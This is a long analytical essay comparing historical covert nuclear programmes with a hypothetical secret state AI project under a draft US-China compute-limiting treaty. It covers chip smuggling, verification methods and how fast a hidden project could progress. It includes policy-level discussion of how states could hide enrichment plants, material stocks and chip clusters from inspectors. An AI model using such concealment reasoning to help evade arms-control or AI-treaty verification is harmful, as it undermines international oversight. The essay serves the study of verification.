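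Uranium enrichment plants can be far smaller than they were in the 1940s. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage from the article describing the wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which had about 12,000 workers and 44 acres under one roof. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp put the price in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

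His main evidence is a historical study of 21 centrifuge programmes, in which he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*). According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, which many developing countries could probably match today. He would keep export controls, which still help stop better centrifuges from spreading and make other methods harder to use.

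The cases in the first table only partly support his argument. Iraq's centrifuge group had a machine working on a test stand within about three years, but it had a great deal of illegal German help. Iran started with a smuggled design and still had a cascade of only 19 machines after some 17 years. Building a plant also takes much more than building a test machine. At the rate its centrifuges were running in 2009, Iran would have needed about 6,000 to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The National Research Council assumes better machines and gets about 1,000. So even if a basic centrifuge is easy to build, a state that relies on basic ones needs a bigger plant.

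Kemp's sample also includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. These cases show that many states could master the technology, but they tell us less about whether a state could run a whole weapons programme while others were looking for it.

Kemp told MIT News that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research programme, and that a lack of this knowledge seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Hymans largely agrees, but he thinks it is the main reason most recent attempts have gone badly, whereas Kemp expects it to stop only a small subset of future ones. Iran's record partly supports both views. Its secret work was very slow, but by 2025 it could build and run advanced centrifuges in large numbers, and it might do better if it had to start a small hidden plant now.

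### How much could stay hidden

The National Research Council tried to estimate how large an undeclared stock or production programme could become before others noticed. It reached very different answers for stocks and for production programmes.

Existing material is easy to hide. A house-sized building could hold hundreds of weapons, and simple shielding blocks most of their radiation. Inspectors can compare a state's declared stock with its old production records, but these records are never exact. The Council thinks the uncertainty is at least 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium.

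But a state cannot safely hide that whole margin. Suppose it has 100 tonnes of material and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tonnes. If the state leaves 0.4 tonnes out of its declaration, the gap has a 94% chance of looking like ordinary measurement error, but the chance falls to about half if it leaves out the full 2 tonnes. The safe amount is therefore roughly a fifth of the uncertainty.

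On this basis, the Council judged in 2005 that the United States and Russia could each hide material for several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could hide enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan for one or two at most. These figures assume that accounting is the only check. A defector or a lucky inspection could expose a much smaller hidden stock.

New production is harder to hide, though this depends on the method. The National Research Council compared plants that could make material for ten bombs a year. A plutonium reactor with that output would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites would detect it. A centrifuge plant would need around 10,000 machines and 10,000 square metres of floor space, but only about 300 kilowatts of power. From outside it could pass for an ordinary large commercial building.

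Air sampling shows a similar contrast. A 1999 study for the IAEA assessed a hypothetical network of 26 sampling stations in the Middle East, watching the areas with enough roads, power and people to support a secret plant. The stations would probably have detected a plant extracting plutonium in 85% of those areas. They would probably have detected a small centrifuge plant, which might release a gram of enriched uranium a year or much less, in 2% of them.

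The Council was still confident that others would eventually find a complete secret programme. Even an experienced state would need several hundred people, any of whom might talk, and 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium a year for ten bombs. The Council also argued that American intelligence had noticed every known bomb programme well before its first device.

That claim is true only in a broad sense. Western governments did suspect Iraq, but they knew almost nothing about its calutrons, and the bombers of 1991 never found Rashdiya. The record also can't include a programme that nobody noticed. The Council's conclusion assumes that states have declared all their nuclear activities and that inspectors can visit suspicious sites, and it doesn't say how long discovery would take. A slow programme would give other governments many chances to find it, but if Kemp is right about small plants, a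 quick one might finish before they did.

### Separating hiding from everything else

These programmes differed in more than whether they had to hide. The states that did not have to hide were mostly richer and had more industry, which makes hiding appear to have caused more delay than it did. Foreign technology sped up some programmes but not others. Israel bought a reactor from France and Pakistan stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, while South Africa developed its enrichment process mostly by itself. Later programmes could draw on published science and designs, so their slow progress may understate how much hiding delayed them. The comparison also omits any programme that was never discovered, so hiding may have been more successful than it appears.

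The comparison still shows that strict secrecy does not have to slow a programme down, since the Soviet Union nearly matched the American pace from first reactor to first test. The Soviet biological programme shows that a legal ban does not keep a programme small if nobody can inspect it. Long delays and failures occurred mostly in countries where outsiders were looking for hidden programmes, could restrict supplies and were willing to punish what they found.

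The comparison cannot provide a general multiplier for hiding, because no two programmes differ only in how much they hid. Even for Iraq, the estimate depends on the starting point. Iraq took about seven years longer than the Americans to get from choosing a method to its first production separators, but only about two years longer when counted from the start of the plant. Hiding probably caused only part of either gap.

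## What a covert AI programme would have to hide under a treaty

A covert AI programme could be in the position of Iraq or Iran only under a treaty. No such treaty exists yet, but researchers have drafted one in enough detail to work out what a violator would have to hide.

### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed draft agreement so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

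Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. The two would form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would keep registers and coordinate inspections.

The draft limits how many arithmetic operations can be used in training, the process that creates an AI model. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are low enough that they would have banned the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft counts operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

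The treaty also restricts *compute*, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Compute is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every group of chips with a total capacity above 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site under continuous monitoring. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the council could cap annual production so that no country built up a large surplus.

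Finally, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, make it cheaper to train, or help someone train it outside the monitored sites. Without these restrictions, limits on compute would soon fail, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. The nuclear regime also has declared sites and controlled supplies, but it never tried to stop scientists worldwide from improving an ordinary commercial technology.

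### What a violator would need

| Input | Who could see it | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers, dealers, customs officers, inspectors | Stocks of bomb material that already exist |
| Power and buildings | Satellites and electricity companies, if the site is large | Oak Ridge for a large site, a centrifuge plant for a small one |
| Chip factories | Equipment suppliers, inspectors, intelligence services | Plants for making bomb material |
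| Specialists | Colleagues, former employers, interviewers | Soviet biological weapons scientists |
| Algorithms | Hardly anyone outside the project | Bomb design studies |
| Money | Budget officials and banks | Germany's secret air force budget |

### Chips

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to fissile material. Frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

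But a treaty on AI would start from a much worse position than the NPT did. Only governments had ever made bomb material in quantity, whereas AI chips are commercial goods owned by companies, universities and governments. By the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s. A switched-off chip gives out no heat or radiation, so a hidden stock would be at least as hard to find as stored plutonium. Chips typically wear out within a few years, though, while plutonium lasts for millennia.

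### Power and buildings

Chips are easier to find when many run together. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use 7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. That is over twenty times the power used by the centrifuge plant that the National Research Council considered, but far less than the heat from the plutonium reactor it considered. About 400 H100s would use no more power than the centrifuge plant. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which makes a site of a given capacity easier to hide.

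The next table uses estimates from Scher and colleagues to show how long a group of chips would take to reach the training limit and how hard those chips would be to find.

| Size of the group | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registering it | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
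| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The targets suggest that the 120-day deadline is unrealistic for the smallest groups of chips. These matter less, because 16 chips would take two years to reach the limit. Groups of about 1,000 chips are more worrying, because they could exceed the limit in under two weeks and nobody is sure that inspectors would find them.

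A more ambitious violator would be more visible. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, would take about four months on 10,000 H100e and more than three years on 1,000. The violator could try to divide the work among several small sites, but the draft would ban research into better ways of doing so. Extra sites would also create the staffing problem that Iraq had with its second enrichment plant.

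### Chip factories

Making advanced chips in secret looks harder than enriching uranium in secret. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory these processors use. The United States and Britain sought similar control over the world's uranium in the 1940s, but the Soviet Union found its own ore. A country cut off from chip suppliers would have to build its own factories.

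China is a partial exception, because it has begun to make notable AI chips with its own supply chain. A country without access to the best chipmaking machines might fall back on older ones, as Iraq did when it chose calutrons. Its chips would be less efficient, so it would need more electricity and floor space for the same capacity, which would make its data centres easier to find.

A declared factory that hid some of its output seems a more realistic danger than a secret factory. The draft treaty would have inspectors follow chips through production, testing, assembly and sale, and would halt production wherever inspectors could not do this. Taiwan could join through a special arrangement like the one under which it already accepts IAEA inspections.

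### Specialists

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and suggest that a few hundred of them are critical. The total rises to perhaps tens of thousands if it includes everyone who might contribute to frontier research. South Africa needed only about 20 people to build its bombs, not counting the people who ran the enrichment plant.

Soviet biological weapons scientists, who worked behind a civilian front, are a closer comparison. A covert AI group could likewise pass for an ordinary software or research team. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview former frontier researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

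The violator's greatest risk would be that someone talked, as Vladimir Pasechnik did about the Soviet programme. The draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. AI researchers might be more willing to talk than bomb scientists were, because some of them believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, including their own families. But a government could select people who did not believe this, and a closed country could watch them and their relatives.

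### Algorithms

Much of the progress in AI comes from ideas about how to train models, which leave far less physical evidence than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check a ban on this kind of work. An earlier study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that about half had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalent chips to develop, or around 10²¹ operations.

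That is half the number of chips the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, and a tenth of the computation anyone would have to report. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small. A state could therefore break the research ban in secret without exceeding either compute limit.

The other half of the innovations needed more computing power, and small experiments are often misleading. People in the industry say that many ideas that work well at a small scale fail at a large one. The benefits of some of the most important innovations also vary with scale. A covert group could collect promising ideas with few chips, but it would need many more to find out which ones were worth using.

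Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking on research. Only eight are meant for covert projects. These include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants, and one is an appeal from national leaders to obey the rules. Another twelve, such as automated code reviews, apply to organisations that have declared themselves. Five apply to declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

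The number of mechanisms is also a poor guide to their combined strength. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, a paper from a research event for arms control specialists, stress that some verification tools are much stronger than others. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, and regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Code review, one of the mechanisms for declared chips, could still help. If a covert group tried to use its discoveries at a large monitored site, inspectors reviewing the training code there could notice undeclared methods.

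Scher concludes that AI research appears harder to detect than past secret weapons work, because it needs relatively few chips, and data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. This seems right for research but is less clear for a whole programme. Bomb design was also easy to hide, and the plants that made the bomb material were usually what exposed a nuclear programme. A covert AI programme would have an equivalent to those plants only if it needed a large data centre.

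### Money

At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100e would cost about $300 million, plus the cost of buildings and power supply. Germany and Iraq both concealed larger sums. Banks and intelligence agencies might spot payments for chips or staff, but most governments that could run a frontier AI project could also hide its cost. Money would be a bigger obstacle for a private group.

### Smuggled chips as a test of export controls

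The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of how well such controls work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country.

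The estimate combines two approaches. Epoch AI, a research group, added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for undetected ones. This gave a middle estimate of about 530,000. Epoch AI also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave a middle estimate of about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, although both approaches depend on guesses. For example, the share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

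C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through gaps between countries' rules and enforcement. Public records evidently show very little of this trade. C4ADS searched them and found chips and shipments worth only about $15 million, whereas American prosecutors allege in a single indictment that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted.

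These controls leak partly because only one side enforces them. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, and reporters for two American newspapers each found dozens of dealers offering them. Under a treaty that both powers enforced, Chinese police would have to shut down those dealers, and buyers would have to register anything above the limit. Buyers can now install smuggled chips in an ordinary data centre, but under the treaty they would have to hide the data centre as well.

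That would help a lot against private smugglers, but much less if the Chinese government itself were breaking the treaty, because the police would work for the violator.

Past smuggling would also make it hard to check China's first declaration. Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100e wide, about two-thirds of its middle estimate for all the compute in China. The National Research Council, by contrast, put the uncertainty in national stocks of bomb material at a few per cent. Dealers' records and inspections could narrow the range considerably, but until then China could leave tens of thousands of chips off its register without contradicting anything the United States knew. China would be suspicious too, because even a small error in the much larger American stock could hide many chips.

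### The case for optimism about verification

Harack, Trager and colleagues are among the more hopeful in their University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states cannot yet verify rules about the work done in data centres, but could after a few years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that AI training works well when spread over many small sites and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.

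Their method relies on *cryptographic commitments*, which are short strings of characters calculated from data. A commitment does not reveal the data but can later be used to prove that nobody has changed it. Equipment in a data centre would produce commitments for the work done there. The owner would later submit the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments and test whether the work had obeyed the rules, without showing the data to either side.

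A Lawfare article argues that the United States and China could use such techniques to check each other's compliance without revealing their own secrets. Older methods often required people to look at sensitive objects such as nuclear weapons. New equipment outside the chips might take only months to develop, whereas new security features inside them would take years to spread.

The main weakness of these techniques is that they work only on computers the inspectors already know about, much as IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha could check only what Iraq had declared. Harack and colleagues recognise that a government can open a laboratory to visitors but cannot easily prove it has no others. Their partial answer is that compute is finite, so the more chips a state accounts for, the fewer it can be hiding. This works only if outsiders have a good estimate of the state's total, and they don't have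 one for China.

### The case for doubt

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned that the difficulty of verification might prevent agreements on AI even if states could agree on the rules. Other specialists in security and arms control have since argued that better technology would not be enough.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the 1963 negotiations on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

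Daley argues that AI could make this kind of dispute worse. More monitoring gives more assurance but also exposes more secrets. Better analytical tools can extract more secrets from the same records, which could give a government a new reason to refuse. A country that expected its lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage would also have little reason to accept any monitoring.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon point out that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse IAEA safeguards with arms control treaties, which let rival states check each other's weapons. The draft agreement needs both kinds of verification, since China and the United States would monitor ordinary companies and watch each other for secret military projects. Panda and McKeon think politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and advise against designing everything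 around the worst case.

The NPT survived North Korea's bomb, and most arms control treaties can withstand a little cheating. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. A government that agreed with them would want near certainty that nobody was cheating, which no inspection system has provided. A government that expected a covert programme to produce only a somewhat better AI model might accept much weaker checks.

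### Stockpiling before the treaty

A government that decided to cheat before signing a treaty could buy chips while that was still legal, and would never have to get them past the treaty's inspectors. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they grasped the stakes. They want intelligence agencies to start estimating other countries' chip stocks before a treaty takes effect.

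North Korea benefited from such a stock when it kept its spent fuel through the eight-year freeze. Hidden chips would wear out over a similar period, but the treaty would also ban the development of better chips, so the old ones would stay competitive for as long as they worked.

A government could also keep trained models. A model consists of a large set of numbers, called *weights*, which anyone with access can copy. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the draft's training limit, and many had publicly available weights. Scher doubts that companies could protect the rest from a well-resourced state. Nuclear inspectors never faced a similar problem, because plutonium can't be copied.

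Stockpiling would remove most of the difficulty of buying in secret, but the government would still have to power and staff its hidden sites for years while people looked for them.

### Breakout

Under the draft treaty, the largest data centres would keep running existing AI services. A country could expel the inspectors and immediately start training new models there. With 100,000 H100-equivalent chips, it could pass the training limit in about three hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Like a state keeping wartime secrets, it would then need to hide only the programme's details and not its existence.

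Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would greatly lengthen this warning time. Scher and colleagues think a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They rejected this option because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Instead, they would cap production and gather chips in places that others could watch and, if necessary, disable. The council might also be able to switch chips off remotely. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow sabotage and military attack.

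Such threats might deter a small country, but bombing data centres in the United States or China would risk nuclear war. The main deterrent for each of the two would be the prospect of the other resuming its own programme. Both countries would also have to react much faster than governments have in the past. The Security Council took more than three years after North Korea's withdrawal to impose sanctions.

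The short times in the table apply to a single training run, which might not produce anything decisive. If the research ban had worked, a country that broke out would start with old methods and researchers who had not done frontier work for years.

### A great power that refuses inspectors

A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to an undeclared site. Under the draft, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council would decide by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse such a visit, although none has ever requested one.

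The draft contains other concessions to the great powers. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. A country would also have a say in who carried out a challenge inspection. These concessions may be necessary to get the two governments to sign, but they would limit scrutiny of the places where a secret programme would be safest.

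The United States and China would still have monitors at each other's declared data centres, as well as their own spies and satellites. Refusing access would look suspicious, and the other side might leave the treaty in response. Even so, either country would be more like the Soviet Union, which kept the military laboratories of its biological weapons programme closed, than like Iraq. A smaller country would have no veto. If it cheated, the world's two strongest states would be looking for its programme, could cut off its chip supply and might attack it.

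### AI systems in place of researchers

Leading AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own researchers. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project now needs both human experts and compute, but it would need only compute once AI systems could do the research.

If AI systems could do much of the research, a covert programme could copy them instead of hiring more scientists, which no secret weapons programme has been able to do. It would then need many fewer people who might defect, answer an interviewer's questions carelessly or raise suspicion by disappearing from their old jobs. It would also have less trouble finding and training enough trustworthy staff, a problem that slowed earlier hidden programmes.

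A covert programme would still need some people to install the chips, maintain the building and give the orders. Inspectors could also monitor AI systems on declared chips more closely than they could decently monitor people. Scher and Thiergart suggested designing AI systems that would refuse to help break an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

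Compute would be the main limit on a covert programme that used AIs as researchers. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so even a small hidden site could support some AI researchers. But their experiments would need the same chips, and testing ideas at scale takes a lot of them. Such a programme could avoid most of the risk of defectors, but to grow, it would still have to find more chips and somewhere to run them.

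## How fast a covert AI programme would go, compared with an open national one

Nobody has publicly documented a covert AI programme under a treaty, so there is no direct evidence of how much a chip shortage would slow one down. But researchers have modelled both an open national project and a hidden one.

Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how far the United States could push AI training if it pooled its chips and spent as heavily as it did on the Moon landings. *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has a branch in which China runs a secret project while a treaty with the United States is in force. Neither is a forecast, since Berg and Ho don't predict that a national project will happen and AI Futures Project calls its scenario a recommendation, known as Plan A.

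### An open national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to artificial general intelligence. The term roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

Berg and Ho defined a national AI project as one in which the government pools private companies' chips and spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That would be about $122 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's 0.4%, or $244 billion at Apollo's 0.8%.

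By one estimate, a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. This figure lies between the results of two calculations. In the first, spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. In the second, extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American customers gives the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI had earlier examined whether training could reach this scale by the end of the decade, and compared with that date, a national project would save about two years. Pooling the chips alone would save about one year, because it would give the largest project four or five times as much compute.

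The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this, partly by using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. They compare this authority to the AAA priority rating Groves used.

Some obstacles would remain even with unlimited political support. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that a project built with existing components might install Chinese sabotage devices in its data centres, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Very large training runs also need a series of smaller trial runs first, and money can't speed these up much.

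Parts of the estimate already look dated. The world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, and AI Futures Project assumes about 200 million at the start of 2029. Growth at a constant rate would give about 96 million at the end of 2027, so a pooled American project could probably have far more than 27 million. Money is also more available than it was. A reader commenting on the scenario put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $148.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. That is well over twice the Apollo rate, though not all of it goes on AI. A national project today would add more through pooling and priority than through its budget.

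### A hidden project under a treaty

In Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. AI keeps improving, but only up to a limit that the two governments raise together. They pause its progress in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and allow superintelligence in 2040 rather than 2030, when it would have arrived without the deal.

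The planners assume that China tries as hard as it can to cheat. In the scenario's supplement on covert projects, China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. If the United States carries out its side competently, the planners estimate that China ends up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. Their median estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

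The branch of the story about a covert project gives it only about 500,000 H100e. This is compatible with the 1.5 million figure, since they are 0.25% and 0.75% of 200 million, and both are inside the interval. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, uses 1.5%, which would be 3 million chips and is slightly above the top of the interval.

500,000 H100e would need about 140 megawatts at the efficiency Berg and Ho expected for 2027. The scenario puts them under a hydroelectric dam, which would supply the power without a suspicious new connection to the grid.

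The planners think other governments would very likely detect a project of this size. In the scenario, they are very confident by 2040 that no such project exists, because of lie detectors and better monitoring. AI Futures Project estimates about a two-thirds chance that lie detectors that good will exist by then. So the planners don't expect a covert project to run for more than a decade, but they wanted to examine that bad case.

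The hidden project gets a lot of help with algorithms because Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, though not their model weights. China's secret researchers can therefore read almost everything the rest of the world discovers. The planners accept this because ideas are hard to contain anyway. They try to make most progress come from adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy. Some methods would also be hard to copy from a paper, such as those that depend on huge collections of training tasks or work only at a large scale.

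Astral Codex Ten reports that even with this help, the hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

| | Open American project | Hidden Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Berg and Ho | AI Futures Project |
| Chips | 27 million H100e | About 500,000 H100e |
| Power | 7.4 gigawatts | About 0.14 gigawatts |
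| New chips | First claim on supplies | Only what it can divert |
| A run that takes the open project 100 days | 100 days | Nearly 15 years |
| Overall pace | About two years ahead of the previous trend | More than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion |

The table's figure of 15 years is 100 days multiplied by 54, the ratio of 27 million to 500,000. No sensible manager would start a training run that long, so the hidden project would have to wait for algorithms that need less compute or train a smaller model.

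### Two hundred times less compute

In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development. The hidden project therefore has 500,000 chips against 100 million, a ratio of 1 to 200.

The project would be less than 200 times slower, because many experiments need only a few chips and researchers can choose the most promising ones when compute is short. The 100 million chips also belong to many companies, which repeat some of one another's work. In terms of the earlier formula, the hidden project has far fewer resources, but it also has less work left to do because it can use published research.

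A simple rule can express this:

slowdown = (compute ratio)ᵃ

The exponent *a* describes how strongly the pace of research depends on compute. If *a* is 1, research with 200 times less compute goes 200 times slower. If *a* is ½, it goes about 14 times slower (the square root of 200), and if *a* is ⅓, about 6 times slower. This rule is an illustration, not the planners' own model. The next table applies it to the range of hidden chip stocks, assuming 200 million chips worldwide.

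| Hidden chips | Share of world total | Research chips elsewhere for each hidden one | Slowdown if *a* = ½ | Slowdown if *a* = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 22 times | 8 times |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 | 14 times | 6 times |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 | 8 times | 4 times |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 | 6 times | 3 times |

The ratio of 1 to 200 also exaggerates the effect of hiding, because it compares a Chinese project with the whole world. China had roughly 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If it kept that share and used half for research, an open Chinese programme would have about 9 million chips, only 18 times as many as the hidden one. If *a* is ½, hiding would slow China by a factor of about four. The rest of the gap exists because China has fewer chips than the United States, just as part of Iraq's delay came from its weak industry.

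### The objection that ten years is too long

One reader was baffled that the covert project would take more than ten years to do one year of work when it can read nearly all the research that everyone else publishes. By this reader's account, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, and a world that kept racing would reach superintelligence in 2031. But the covert project seems to need until about 2043 to match top human experts in every field, and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. The reader also thought China would never accept a pause that left it a year behind, so the covert project should start close to the frontier.

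AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it, citing the figures of 500,000 and 200 million. It added that the number of algorithms that leak to the project also matters, and that this is one of the main reasons Plan A relies on adding chips.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Taking fourteen years instead of one is a 14-fold slowdown, which is what the rule gives for a ratio of 200 when *a* is ½, but the match is partly luck. In a race, the number of chips keeps growing and AI systems take over more of the research, so the last year before superintelligence involves an enormous amount of work. A hidden project would have to do that work with a fixed stock of chips and far fewer AI researchers. But it could draw on many years of other people's published discoveries, which the rule leaves out.

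*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a rival that has its own industry and doesn't have to hide. The rival starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from abroad. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, presumably because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. By contrast, the hidden project in Plan A has to go beyond the point where others stopped, with a tiny share of the chips.

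### If algorithms improve quickly

Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. If the hidden project could use all the improvements made elsewhere, it could wait until its own chips were enough for a training run that once needed 200 times as many.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time to make up for 200 times fewer chips |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.8 years |
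| 1.7 times (half as fast as 3 times) | 9.6 years |
| 1.3 times | 20 years |

If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate of about threefold a year, the hidden project would need about five years instead of more than ten. The slow pace in the scenario therefore depends heavily on whether governments can slow algorithmic progress.

Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress in two ways. It requires companies to publish their discoveries, which gives them less reason to pay for research, and it has regulators restrict the more dangerous kinds of research. One critic, who had read much of the plan, doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two, because officials would struggle to judge small improvements made in many countries. In the table, the hidden project waits 9.6 years if the rate of progress is halved. Another reader pointed out that publishing can attract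 talented researchers, as it did for DeepMind and the early OpenAI. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's writers, found that argument compelling. According to the same reader, Dean agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

The table probably overstates how fast a hidden project would go, since some improvements appear only when people train very large models. One commenter estimated, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. If that is right, only a minority of improvements would suit a small hidden site. Even so, researchers can do much of the early work with a handful of chips.

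Faster progress would also make the project harder to find, because a smaller site would be enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that new training methods can also spread the work over ordinary consumer chips.

### If AI systems do the research

Automated research could help a small project more than its share of chips suggests. If one H100e could run one automated AI researcher at human speed, a tenth of the hidden stock could run 50,000, ten times as many researchers as the leading AI companies employed in 2025. The automated researchers could also work day and night.

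Chips for experiments would run out first. More researchers would help choose and analyse experiments better, but the number of large experiments would stay the same. In the rule above, *a* is lower if good ideas are scarce and higher if tests are scarce.

The open side would also have AI systems doing research, and many more of them. In a race, these systems quickly help build better ones, which is why one year is so productive. Under the treaty, governments limit how companies use AI for research, while a hidden project could use it fully. The hidden project's advantage would be greatest if its AI systems could already do research with little human help at the start.

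### If the chips wear out

Another commenter wrote that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and did not remember the supplement dealing with this. If that is right, 500,000 chips would provide about 2.5 million chip-years, compared with 7 million if the stock stayed full from 2030 to 2044. Without replacements, the project would lose nearly two-thirds of its compute, most of it in the years when it expected to succeed.

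The managers could hold some chips in reserve, but this would only spread the same work over a longer time. They could also divert newer, faster chips later, but every diversion would risk exposing the project.

Cheating inside declared data centres might be easier, although inspectors would know where to look. A reader noted that the scenario's transparency plan acknowledges that someone could hide forbidden research in approved work. Secretly using 1% of the 100 million research chips would add a million H100e, twice the hidden project's stock, and treaty members would maintain them.

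### If the treaty comes late

Each year a ban was delayed, there would be more chips to hide. A quarter of one per cent of the world's compute was about 55,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but would be about 500,000 at the start of 2029 on AI Futures Project's figures. More of the difficult research would also be finished, and a cheating government could keep copies of better models.

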